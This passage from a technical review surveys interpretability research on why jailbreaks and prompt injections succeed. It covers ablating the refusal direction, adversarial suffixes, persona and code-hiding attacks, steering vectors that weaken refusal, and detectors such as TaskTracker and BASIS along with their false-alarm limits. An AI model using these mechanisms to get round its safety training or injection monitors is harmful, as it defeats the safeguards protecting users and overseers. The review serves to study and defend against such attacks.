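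|---|---|---|---|
| Task replacement | Low | Low | Restores refusal |
| Untriggered refusal | High | Low | Little |
| Outweighed refusal | High | High | Little |

Strengthening the refusal signal could stop the attack in all three cases, so that experiment would not distinguish them. A low harm signal also does not establish that the task was replaced, because a model could correctly represent a question about mixing two cleaning products but fail to represent the mixture as dangerous. To show that an attack replaced the task, researchers would also have to measure the task representation, but studies of jailbreaks have mostly measured harm and refusal.

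### The refusal direction

This line of research began with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave 13 open chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They did this at every layer, at each token that the chat format adds after the user's instruction. The refusal direction is the vector they chose from these candidates because it best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

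To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it. With r̂ for r scaled to a length of 1,

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

If x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), for example, x′ is (0, 4). They did this at every layer and token so that later layers could not reintroduce the direction. The models had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests before the change but complied with many of them afterward. Adding r at a single layer instead caused refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

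Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect of removing the refusal direction in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, a study of whether safety training affects how models talk about minds. When they removed the direction from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 2–8% to 77–100%. The models also rated themselves about two points higher for consciousness on a ten-point scale, so the direction affects more than refusals of dangerous requests. Their accuracy at reasoning about other people's beliefs did not change significantly.

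A model can evidently stop refusing harmful requests without losing its ability to do tasks. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights to remove refusal permanently, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 points on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The edited Llama 2 models also seemed to keep following their developer's instructions. With a system prompt that included an instruction to avoid harmful content, the 7B version complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 80% without the prompt. For the 70B version, the figures were 4% and 63%. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the edit disables the trained refusal but leaves the model able to obey an instruction not to cause harm.

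Blocking refusal is therefore enough to jailbreak a model. But these experiments edit the model directly, and a written prompt might work differently.

### Separating harm from refusal

Measuring the refusal direction alone cannot show whether an attack replaced the task or kept refusal from being triggered. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Because the model also refuses the harmful ones, this difference mixes harmfulness with refusal. If an attack lowers activation along the direction, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so but no longer refuse.

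In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the marks that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused much less often without the closing marks.

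At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of harmful instructions that it went on to accept resembled those of other harmful instructions. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those of harmless instructions that it accepted. Harmless instructions that it refused were represented like other harmless instructions at the first position and like refused harmful ones at the second. The earlier position therefore carries information about harm, and the later one about whether the model will refuse.

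The researchers then built a harm direction from the difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse, so the researchers needed another test to show that the two directions do different things.

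Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". They give these typical answers.

| Request | No change | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harm direction changed the model's judgement, but the refusal direction led to "No" in both cases, even though "No" is the wrong answer for the harmful request. This looks more like a fixed push towards refusal words than a decision to decline. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that a model that says "No" here has answered the question rather than refused. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that mean refusal in the context.

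The refusal signal was low across the jailbreaks tested, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. Used as a detector on Qwen2, the harm signal flagged 75% of the successful prompts that relied on persuasion. In those cases the model's activations represented the request as harmful but the model still complied, as we would expect from untriggered refusal. In the other 25%, the jailbreak may have replaced the task, or the model may simply have misjudged the request.

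The harm signal also persisted after further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that such training mostly changes how a model responds to harmful instructions and barely changes its judgement of harm.

### From recognised harm to refusal

If the harm signal can cause refusals, and a jailbreak leaves it in place, then the attack has to interfere somewhere between the signal and the refusal. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for the parts of the model that connect them, using harmful requests and politically censored topics as test cases. In Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, one attention head in the intermediate layers starts a signal towards refusal, and a group of later heads strengthens it.

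Frank identified the first head by exchanging activations between runs. In all three models, disabling it suppressed most of the later contributions Frank tested. A quicker search of nine other models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, found candidates in similarly few places but did not establish that they have the same function. Frank calls the first head a gate because it triggers later heads, which is not necessarily gating in the statistical sense.

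This route to refusal is easy to interrupt because it depends on so few heads. If an attack keeps the first head from responding, the model will not refuse, even if other activations clearly encode that the request is harmful.

Arditi and colleagues had found something similar in Qwen 1.8B when they studied an adversarial suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a request. They ran 128 harmful requests with the suffix, with a random suffix of the same length, and with no suffix. The random suffixes left the refusal signal high, but the adversarial one reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

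Like meaningless suffixes, prompt injections draw attention away from the original instruction, but they also give the model another task. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model. They cite earlier work which found that such suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harm. If that holds for the same models, the suffix is a case of untriggered refusal.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding a blank image to harmful text raised the success rate against LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that handles images and text, by 28%. This is another case with no obvious second task, because a blank image doesn't seem to give the model anything harmless to do in place of the request.

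Wei and colleagues compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. If a jailbreak made a harmful request look harmless to the model, the third group should resemble the first. However, a linear probe separated all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and late layers. The probe may have relied on wording, because a harmful request contains harmful words whether or not the model recognises the harm. The answers are better evidence, because many contained warnings about risk, ethics or the law, which a model would have little reason to add if it took the request to be harmless.

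### One mechanism or many

These studies each cover a few attacks. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) used 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts to test whether different attacks work in the same way. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between a model's activations on the same request with and without the attack. They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it processed other types of attack that had previously succeeded.

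The vectors also worked against other types of attack. For example, a vector from an attack that dictates how the answer should begin could stop an attack that uses a meaningless suffix. The researchers suspected that the attacks all tend to lower the harm signal, so they removed the harm direction from each vector and repeated the test. The table gives the share of previously successful attacks that still succeeded.

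| Model | Whole jailbreak vector | Vector without its harm part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

The harm part accounted for much of the effect in four of these models but almost none in MPT 7B. Even in those four, what remained still did better than a random vector. Ball and colleagues conclude that reducing the perception of harm is a central mechanism in most models but not the only one.

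The results may overstate how much the attacks have in common. Subtracting a vector that lowers the harm signal raises that signal, and raising it makes these models refuse even harmless questions. Subtracting one vector could therefore stop many attacks that work in different ways. The subtraction also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 points, so it affected more than the jailbreak. But adding the vectors to plain harmful requests produced jailbreaks far more often than adding random vectors, which suggests that they contain part of what makes the attacks work.

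The attacks that lowered the harm signal most were not the most successful, so lowering the signal does not fully explain why attacks succeed. The largest drops came from attacks that mix the request with distractions or poems, while one persona attack reduced the signal comparatively little in Qwen and succeeded 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which correspond to untriggered refusal and outweighed refusal.

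Their measure of harm can also fall when the model's recognition of harm has not changed. They used cosine similarity, which depends on everything else in the activation, and a long jailbreak adds a good deal of unrelated content. Suppose an activation has 3 units along the harm direction and 4 units at right angles to it. Its similarity to the harm direction is 3/5, or 0.6. If the attack increases the 4 units to 9 by adding unrelated content, the similarity falls to 3/√90, or about 0.32, though the harm component is still 3.

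Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about a shared mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether an attack would succeed. The probes' accuracy on methods included in their training data was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in two others. Their accuracy on a method left out of training typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The probes transferred fairly well only in a Mistral model with little safety training.

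Part of the explanation may be that the probes learned to identify the attack method. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the best method succeeded about 40% of the time and the median method 4%, so a probe could do well on familiar attacks just by identifying the method, which would not help with a new one.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Nonlinear probes, which can detect combinations of features that no single direction captures, changed the models' behaviour more than linear probes did. Some of these changes nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests, so these combinations influence the output. One harm direction and one refusal direction therefore don't fully describe jailbreaks.

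The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without an attack, which shows what attacks have in common as text. Kirch and colleagues compared attacks that worked with attacks that failed, which comes closer to explaining why attacks work. Simple directions also do poorly on this second comparison in other work. In *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, Chia and Pan (2025) distinguished successful from failed attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 69% accuracy, compared with 56% from the text alone. Moving the activations from the "failed" average towards the "successful" one had a statistically significant effect on only 9 of 99 prompts.

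### Sorting the attacks

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the three explanations most directly. It measures harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues had, for successful attacks from three families. The pattern below comes from layer 27 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results.

| Attack family | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Closest explanation |
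|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona without rules | High | Low | Untriggered refusal |
| Rewriting the request in milder terms | Low | High | Outweighed refusal, in part |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Low | Low | Task replacement |

The choice of layer matters. Around layer 12 the harm and refusal directions nearly coincide, so measurements there could not separate the explanations.

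Persona attacks look least like task replacement, which is surprising because they openly tell the model to play a different part. The persona may well change how the model represents its own character, but the request remains recognisably harmful. Angell and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that persona attacks also transfer between models much more often than cipher attacks. They attribute this to representations that models share, whereas ciphers exploit the quirks of one model.

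None of the explanations fits rewritten requests well. The model complied although the refusal signal was active, as would happen if refusal were outweighed. But the model should then also have recognised the harm, and the harm signal was low. The refusal signal may have been a weak reaction to suspicious wording. Persuasion, a related technique, mostly left the harm signal high in Zhao and colleagues' tests on Qwen2, so attacks that seem similar to a reader can work differently.

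The harm and refusal signals rise once the model starts to answer. Chua and colleagues built a second pair of harm and refusal directions from the models' responses, and measured each attack family at the point in the response where its signals peaked. Both signals became strong for the persona and rewriting attacks, but only moderate for code. They think the model recognises the harm as it writes but is by then committed to the answer. If so, an attack that began as untriggered refusal continues as outweighed refusal, with the opening of the model's own answer outweighing refusal. However, the answer contains harmful text, so the signals could be a reaction to what the model has just written.

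Switching to another language may also work because the request triggers refusal only weakly. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction from one language works in others. So when a model answers a harmful request in a less common language, it seems to have a refusal mechanism that would work in that language, but the request fails to activate it. Forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues explain by role confusion, may bypass refusal in a different way, because the model seems to treat the decision to comply as already made.

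That leaves code as the best candidate for task replacement. Both signals are low, much as they would be for a harmless prompt, and completing a program is a real task that could replace answering the request. But the harm signal may be low simply because of where it was measured. Zhao and colleagues found that, among neighbouring tokens, only the last token of the instruction grouped prompts by harm. When a request is hidden in code, that token may be a bracket at the end of a program, some distance from the words that reveal the request. The model could have represented the harm at an earlier token, where Chua and colleagues did not measure it.

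## Steering the task through a model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations directly, whereas a written attack can change them only through the text the model reads. Researchers can therefore use steering to see what happens when an internal signal changes but the prompt does not. Few attackers can steer a model, but developers sometimes steer their own, and this can make written attacks easier.

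### Layer, position and strength

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t:

h′(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ, t) + αv

Researchers often compute v the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting a model's average activations on texts without some behaviour from its average activations on texts with it. A negative α pushes the model away from that behaviour.

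The choice of layer matters because a direction that represents a concept at one layer may mean little at another. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested steering at every second layer in several models. Steering worked best at one layer in each model, such as layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and had no clear effect at most layers.

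The token positions where a vector is added determine how long the steering lasts. Todd and colleagues added function vectors only at the last token of the prompt. Many steering studies add the vector at every token the model generates, so the steering continues throughout the answer.

Steering needs enough strength to change the output, but too much breaks the text. For example, strengthening the "Python" heads too far made a model repeat the word "Python". *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this with a simplified model and checks its predictions on eleven language models. In the simplified model, each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible next token, and the amount differs between tokens. In an invented example, "the", "wedding" and "bride" start with scores of 4, 2 and 0, and a vector for weddings adds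 0, 2 and 3 per unit, which gives the following probabilities.

| Strength | "the" | "wedding" | "bride" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 4 | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

As the steering strength increases, "wedding" first becomes more likely, then gives way to the token that the vector promotes most. At strength 6 the model writes "bride" almost regardless of context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall like this in their model, and that tokens unrelated to the target peak at lower strengths than related ones. In the middle range, the model therefore favours the topic but can still vary its words. Real models also rescale the residual stream before each module reads it, so a very large added vector overwhelms the original activation and the information it carries about the prompt.

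The same limit applies to harmful behaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B with vectors built from how training on insecure code changed its activations. As they increased the strength, coherent harmful answers became more common, then less common as the output degenerated. Strengths are hard to compare between studies because the size of the change to the activations also depends on the length of v.

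### Examples and steering as two ways to shift a belief

Hendel and colleagues found that an injected task vector could override the examples in a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues offer a formula for how the two combine. They treat the model as if it held a belief, meaning a probability, about which concept applies, such as whether it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, while steering changes how likely the concept was before any evidence. By Bayes' rule, these effects add up in log-odds:

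L = b + aα + γNᵏ

L is the log-odds that the concept applies, b is the value of L without examples or steering, and N is the number of examples. The constant a sets the weight of steering, and γ sets the weight of the examples. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The probability that the concept applies is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ).

Suppose, using invented values, that b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and k is 0.5. With 16 examples and no steering, L is −6 + 4 = −2. Steering at strength 1 adds 2, which raises L to 0 and gives the concept a probability of 50%.

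| Examples | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 (0.2%) | −4 (1.8%) | −2 (12%) |
| 4 | −4 (1.8%) | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) |
| 16 | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) | +2 (88%) |
| 36 | 0 (50%) | +2 (88%) | +4 (98%) |

Steering always adds the same amount to the log-odds, so it changes the probability most near 50%. The number of examples needed to reach that point is

N* = [−(b + aα) / γ]^(1/k)

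which gives 36 without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether statements were something they would say. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and the researchers steered the models towards or away from that persona. They fitted the four constants to the results at most of the steering strengths and predicted the results at the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and predictions of N* had a correlation of 0.97. The formula also worked for a task that required learning scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news, with a correlation of 0.96. It failed at high steering strengths, where answers to the persona questions fell to chance even after many examples.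 In one small model, steering had no clear effect.

The formula's close fit does not show that models compute with Bayes' rule. Any process in which examples and steering move an activation along the same direction could produce similar curves. Most of the predictions were also for steering strengths that fell between others the researchers had used. And the formula describes averages over many prompts, not single answers.

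The experiment suggests that steering did more than favour one word. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a fixed push towards "yes" would produce more matching answers in the first half and fewer in the second. That could hardly explain why the overall share of matching answers rose from below half to above half. Steering's effect on the word "yes" must have depended on the statement, which is gating in the statistical sense, even though its effect on the persona was a fixed push.

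If tasks behave like these personas, an attack only has to make another task more likely, without erasing the original. Near the crossover, a small change is enough.

### How harmless aims weaken refusal

A developer might steer a model to refuse fewer harmless requests or to answer in a set format. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tried both in three open chat models. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing opening and a complying one. They built a JSON vector from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

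Both vectors also made the models answer harmful requests more often. On 400 such requests with no jailbreak, the compliance vector raised the share answered from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. An automated attack that rewrites requests succeeded 77% of the time against Llama 2 without steering, 95% with compliance steering, and 89% with JSON steering.

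The compliance result is not very surprising, because that vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is better evidence that an unrelated aim can weaken refusal. Steering changed the models' output probabilities most in the first few tokens, so a push towards the opening bracket of a JSON answer may displace the "I can't" that begins a refusal. Xiong and colleagues also report that steering moved harmful prompts towards harmless ones inside the model, which would mean a weaker harm signal. For JSON, they report that 58% of prompts crossed the boundary, but they measured this on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps distort distances.

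Steering a model towards a personality trait can make it easier or harder to jailbreak. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used vectors to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of the six models, the effect under one simple attack depended closely on the angle between the vector and the refusal direction (correlations between −0.92 and −0.95), and vectors that pointed away from refusal made the attack more likely to succeed.

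Yet when the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in jailbreak success shrank by only 11% to 25%. This suggests that the overlap causes only some of the harm, even though it predicts the harm well. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may recreate the removed part.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore used optimisation to find a better direction to remove, one whose removal would restore refusal of harmful requests, keep the intended effect of steering, and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average success rates for harmful requests over three steered traits and seven conditions, six of them with a jailbreak.

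| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors had, on average, 88% to 113% of the original effect on the trait, and also worked against three kinds of attack that the optimisation had not used. Much of the loss of safety can therefore be separated from the intended effect. But the optimisation also rewarded refusal above the normal level, and the corrected vector left Qwen2.5 7B safer than it was without steering, so some of the improvement may come from added caution that offsets the damage.

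Ordinary quality checks can miss a loss of safety caused by steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that steering models against excessive refusal largely preserved their general abilities but consistently made them less safe when the test conditions changed.

### Noticing and recovering

A steered model still has the user's request in its context, so it could in principle return to that request. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues tested this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), using 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they steered every generated token towards an unrelated concept, such as body positions. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance, then counted the answers in which the model openly started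 again, with words such as "wait, that's not right".

Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models improved in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. With a prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the 70B model's rate of improved answers rose to 14.8%. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetitive text.

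Reading the off-topic text was enough to prompt a restart, so the restarts do not show that the model detected the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, as if it had written them, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched test. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's, so the continued steering mainly made recovery harder.

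It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With the steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The two openings were the same length, so on-topic text accounts for only about half of the gain. The model's correction may be a stronger reminder of the request, or correcting itself may engage another process. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction cut the number of restarts by a quarter, while switching off random features did not reduce successful recoveries.

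Other work tests whether models can report when they are being steered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open-weight models detect injected vectors at moderate rates with no false alarms, and that they acquire this ability in the later stages of training. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that much smaller models can be trained to detect them reliably. But a model that detects steering may not recover from it. After McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, the model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

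Even the 70B model openly restarted in fewer than one in ten answers. The successful recoveries show that steering can control the answer for a while without destroying the information the model needs to return to its task.

### Who can steer a model

Someone who hides a command in a web page cannot add vectors to the model that reads it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can steer their own copy. They can also retrain it or edit its weights to remove refusal, as Arditi and colleagues did, so steering is mostly an easier way to do what they could already do. Other people are at risk when they use vectors from strangers. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that a tampered vector can work as described on harmless prompts and still weaken refusal on harmful ones.

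Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that editing a model's activations can replace what the model takes its request to be. If a company hosts the model, an outsider would have to break into the server to make such an edit. The edit would not appear in a log of prompts, although an intruder with that much control could often change the prompts or answers directly.

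An attacker can exploit the side effects of a developer's own steering without access to the model's internals. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the developer applied the vector, and the attacker could only send prompts and read the answers. The belief formula suggests that steering could also help an attacker who fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, by reducing the number of examples needed. In the illustration above, steering at strength 1 cut that number from 36 to 16. It would fall in the same way here if the developer's vector and the attacker's examples shifted the same belief, but neither study tested this.

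## Defences that monitor or protect the task

Recent models resist most prompt injections, but some still get through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers used instructions in outside content to try to make agents steal data, destroy it or move money. An attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies apparently used different sets of attacks, so these rates don't show which company's model is more resistant.

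The number of attempts matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 0.6%, this comes to about 9% for 15 attempts and 45% for 100.

Safeguards around the model provide some of the protection. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on a browser agent running the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

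OpenAI credits much of its improvement to training against an automated attacker. This training changes the model's behaviour but doesn't reveal what changed inside it. Defences that read or alter the model's internal state provide more evidence about whether attacks work by replacing a task representation.

### Comparing activations before and after a document

*Are you still on track!?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, which looks for signs that outside text has moved a model away from the user's task. The paper calls this task drift. The method has four steps.

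1. Give the model the user's request, followed by a prompt to list the requests it is about to carry out.
2. Record the activation at the last token, before the model writes anything.
3. Do the same with the request and the outside document together.
4. Subtract the first activation from the second, and let a linear probe classify the difference.

In symbols, the probe reads

drift = h(request and document) − h(request)

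The subtraction removes much of what the user's request contributes, so the probe only has to detect that a document has added a task and doesn't need a list of legitimate ones.

The researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples, mostly by inserting a second task into paragraphs from question-answering collections. The inserted tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test data also included jailbreaks and malicious requests. Probes at layer 23 had ranking scores between 0.994 and 0.999 (as before, 0.5 is chance) in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B.

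This was a striking result in 2024, particularly because the probes transferred to kinds of attack that were not in their training data. But the probes learned to distinguish documents with an inserted instruction from documents without one, whether or not the model followed the instruction. A model that detects an injected command but doesn't follow it could produce the same difference as a model that follows it. The near-perfect score therefore shows that the presence of a second task can be decoded, but not whether the model is carrying out that task.

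### Harmless text in the same format

A detector can also score well without recognising attacks. If the attacks in a test come from one collection and the harmless texts from another, a probe can separate them by length, layout or topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding longer documents to their tests. Gupta and Tembey cite later work in which probes relied on which dataset a text came from and did much worse on collections left out of training.

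Gupta and Tembey controlled the format more strictly by giving every prompt in their comparison the same system message, a line for the task and a field for external content. Attacks and harmless prompts therefore differed only in the task and the external content. The table gives each signal's score over all attacks, successful and failed.

| Signal | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the presence of an injection (PIShield) | 0.79 | 0.94 |
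| Probe trained on agents that had just read an injection | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Attack-related words decoded from activations | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Attention leaving the instruction | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Role probe | 0.71 | 0.77 |

None of the signals reached 0.99, and the best one in Qwen3.6 was the worst in Gemma 4. TaskTracker was not in the comparison, so its score under these conditions is unknown. PIShield, the closest method tested, also applies a linear probe to the last token of the prompt but does not subtract a reading taken before the document. TaskTracker may share PIShield's tendency to score failed attacks higher than successful ones, since its probes also learn to detect whether an attack is present.

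The comparison puts the detectors at a disadvantage in other ways. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, and they had to adapt several methods to a format those methods were not designed for.

### Predicting whether an attack will work

A detector that rejects every injected document also rejects work the model would have done correctly. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a defence that tries to reject only the attacks the model is about to obey. For each attention head, it measures how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside data:

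ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

One linear probe uses these ratios to estimate whether the data contain an injection. Another, trained only on attacks, estimates whether the model will follow it. The system refuses the input only if both estimates exceed their thresholds.

The benefit is clearest when the model is already fairly robust. Without any defence, Qwen3 8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks when judging the sentiment of texts under the plainest developer instructions. Attention Tracker, used as a detector, rejected all 322. BASIS rejected only 12.4% of them, but let through eight attacks that succeeded. Across six models and four tasks, BASIS caught 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and needlessly rejected 18% of those that would have failed.

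The two probes relied on largely different heads. In Mistral Nemo, the presence probe used seven heads for a summarising task, mostly in the lower layers. The obedience probe used 149, mainly in the middle and upper layers, which fits the late peak in Wen and colleagues' patching experiments. The presence probe was also poor at predicting which attacks would succeed (0.71), while the obedience probe was good at it (0.95).

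The presence probe and Attention Tracker both scored 1.000 in these tests, but Attention Tracker scored only 0.79 and 0.71 against Gupta and Tembey's matched text. The studies used different models and attacks, but the perfect scores are probably partly due to an easy test.

Qin and colleagues also found that changing the developer's prompt to restate the task after the outside data and add an explicit safety rule cut the attacks' success by 30 to 70 percentage points in most combinations of model and task. This makes sense if models assemble much of the task just before they use it, because the restated task is close to where the answer begins.

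### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most documents that an agent reads contain no injection, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless documents. Out of a million documents, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

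| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Half would also be real with the original detector if attackers had poisoned 1 document in 100. A score such as 0.99 averages over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the one an operator chooses.

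False alarms also interrupt legitimate work. An agent that reads 20 harmless documents for one task would trigger at least one false alarm 18% of the time. An operator could pass flagged documents to a second, equally accurate detector. If the two detectors' errors were independent, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But two probes that read the same activations are likely to misclassify the same documents.

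Monitoring what the agent does can provide more independent evidence. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small model on logs of agents' tool calls, with each step labelled as normal, the entry point of an attack, hijacked, or an attack the agent resisted. The detector doesn't need access to the agent's activations, so it can monitor models whose weights are secret. It raised no alarm on any of 218 resisted attacks, and flagged 2.9% of harmless logs that are easily mistaken for attacks. The false-alarm rate would presumably be lower on ordinary logs.

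An operator can use the step labels to see which actions to undo, but a detector that needs a completed log cannot prevent those actions. The logs were also synthetic and came from a single generator. A simple lookup of names and other details could identify hijacked logs in this collection with 86% accuracy, so the detector may do worse on logs from real agents.

### Gates on attention

A defence can limit how much outside text influences the model instead of raising an alarm. Shilov and colleagues developed attention gates, which are the closest engineered counterpart to the gating that psychologists and neuroscientists describe.

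1. Software outside the model labels each token as trusted (the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own text), untrusted (usually tool output) or template (the marks of the chat format).
2. Each attention head has a learned number g for every pair of labels, one for the token that is gathering information and one for the token it attends to.
3. The function σ, the same S-shaped curve as in the Stroop network, turns g into a gate between 0 and 1.
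4. The head multiplies each token's raw attention weight by the gate, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

Before rescaling, the weight on a token is

weight = σ(g) × e^(score)

where the score is the head's ordinary measure of how relevant the token is. If a head applied the same gate to every token, the rescaling would cancel it, so only differences between gates matter. When every token has the same label, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

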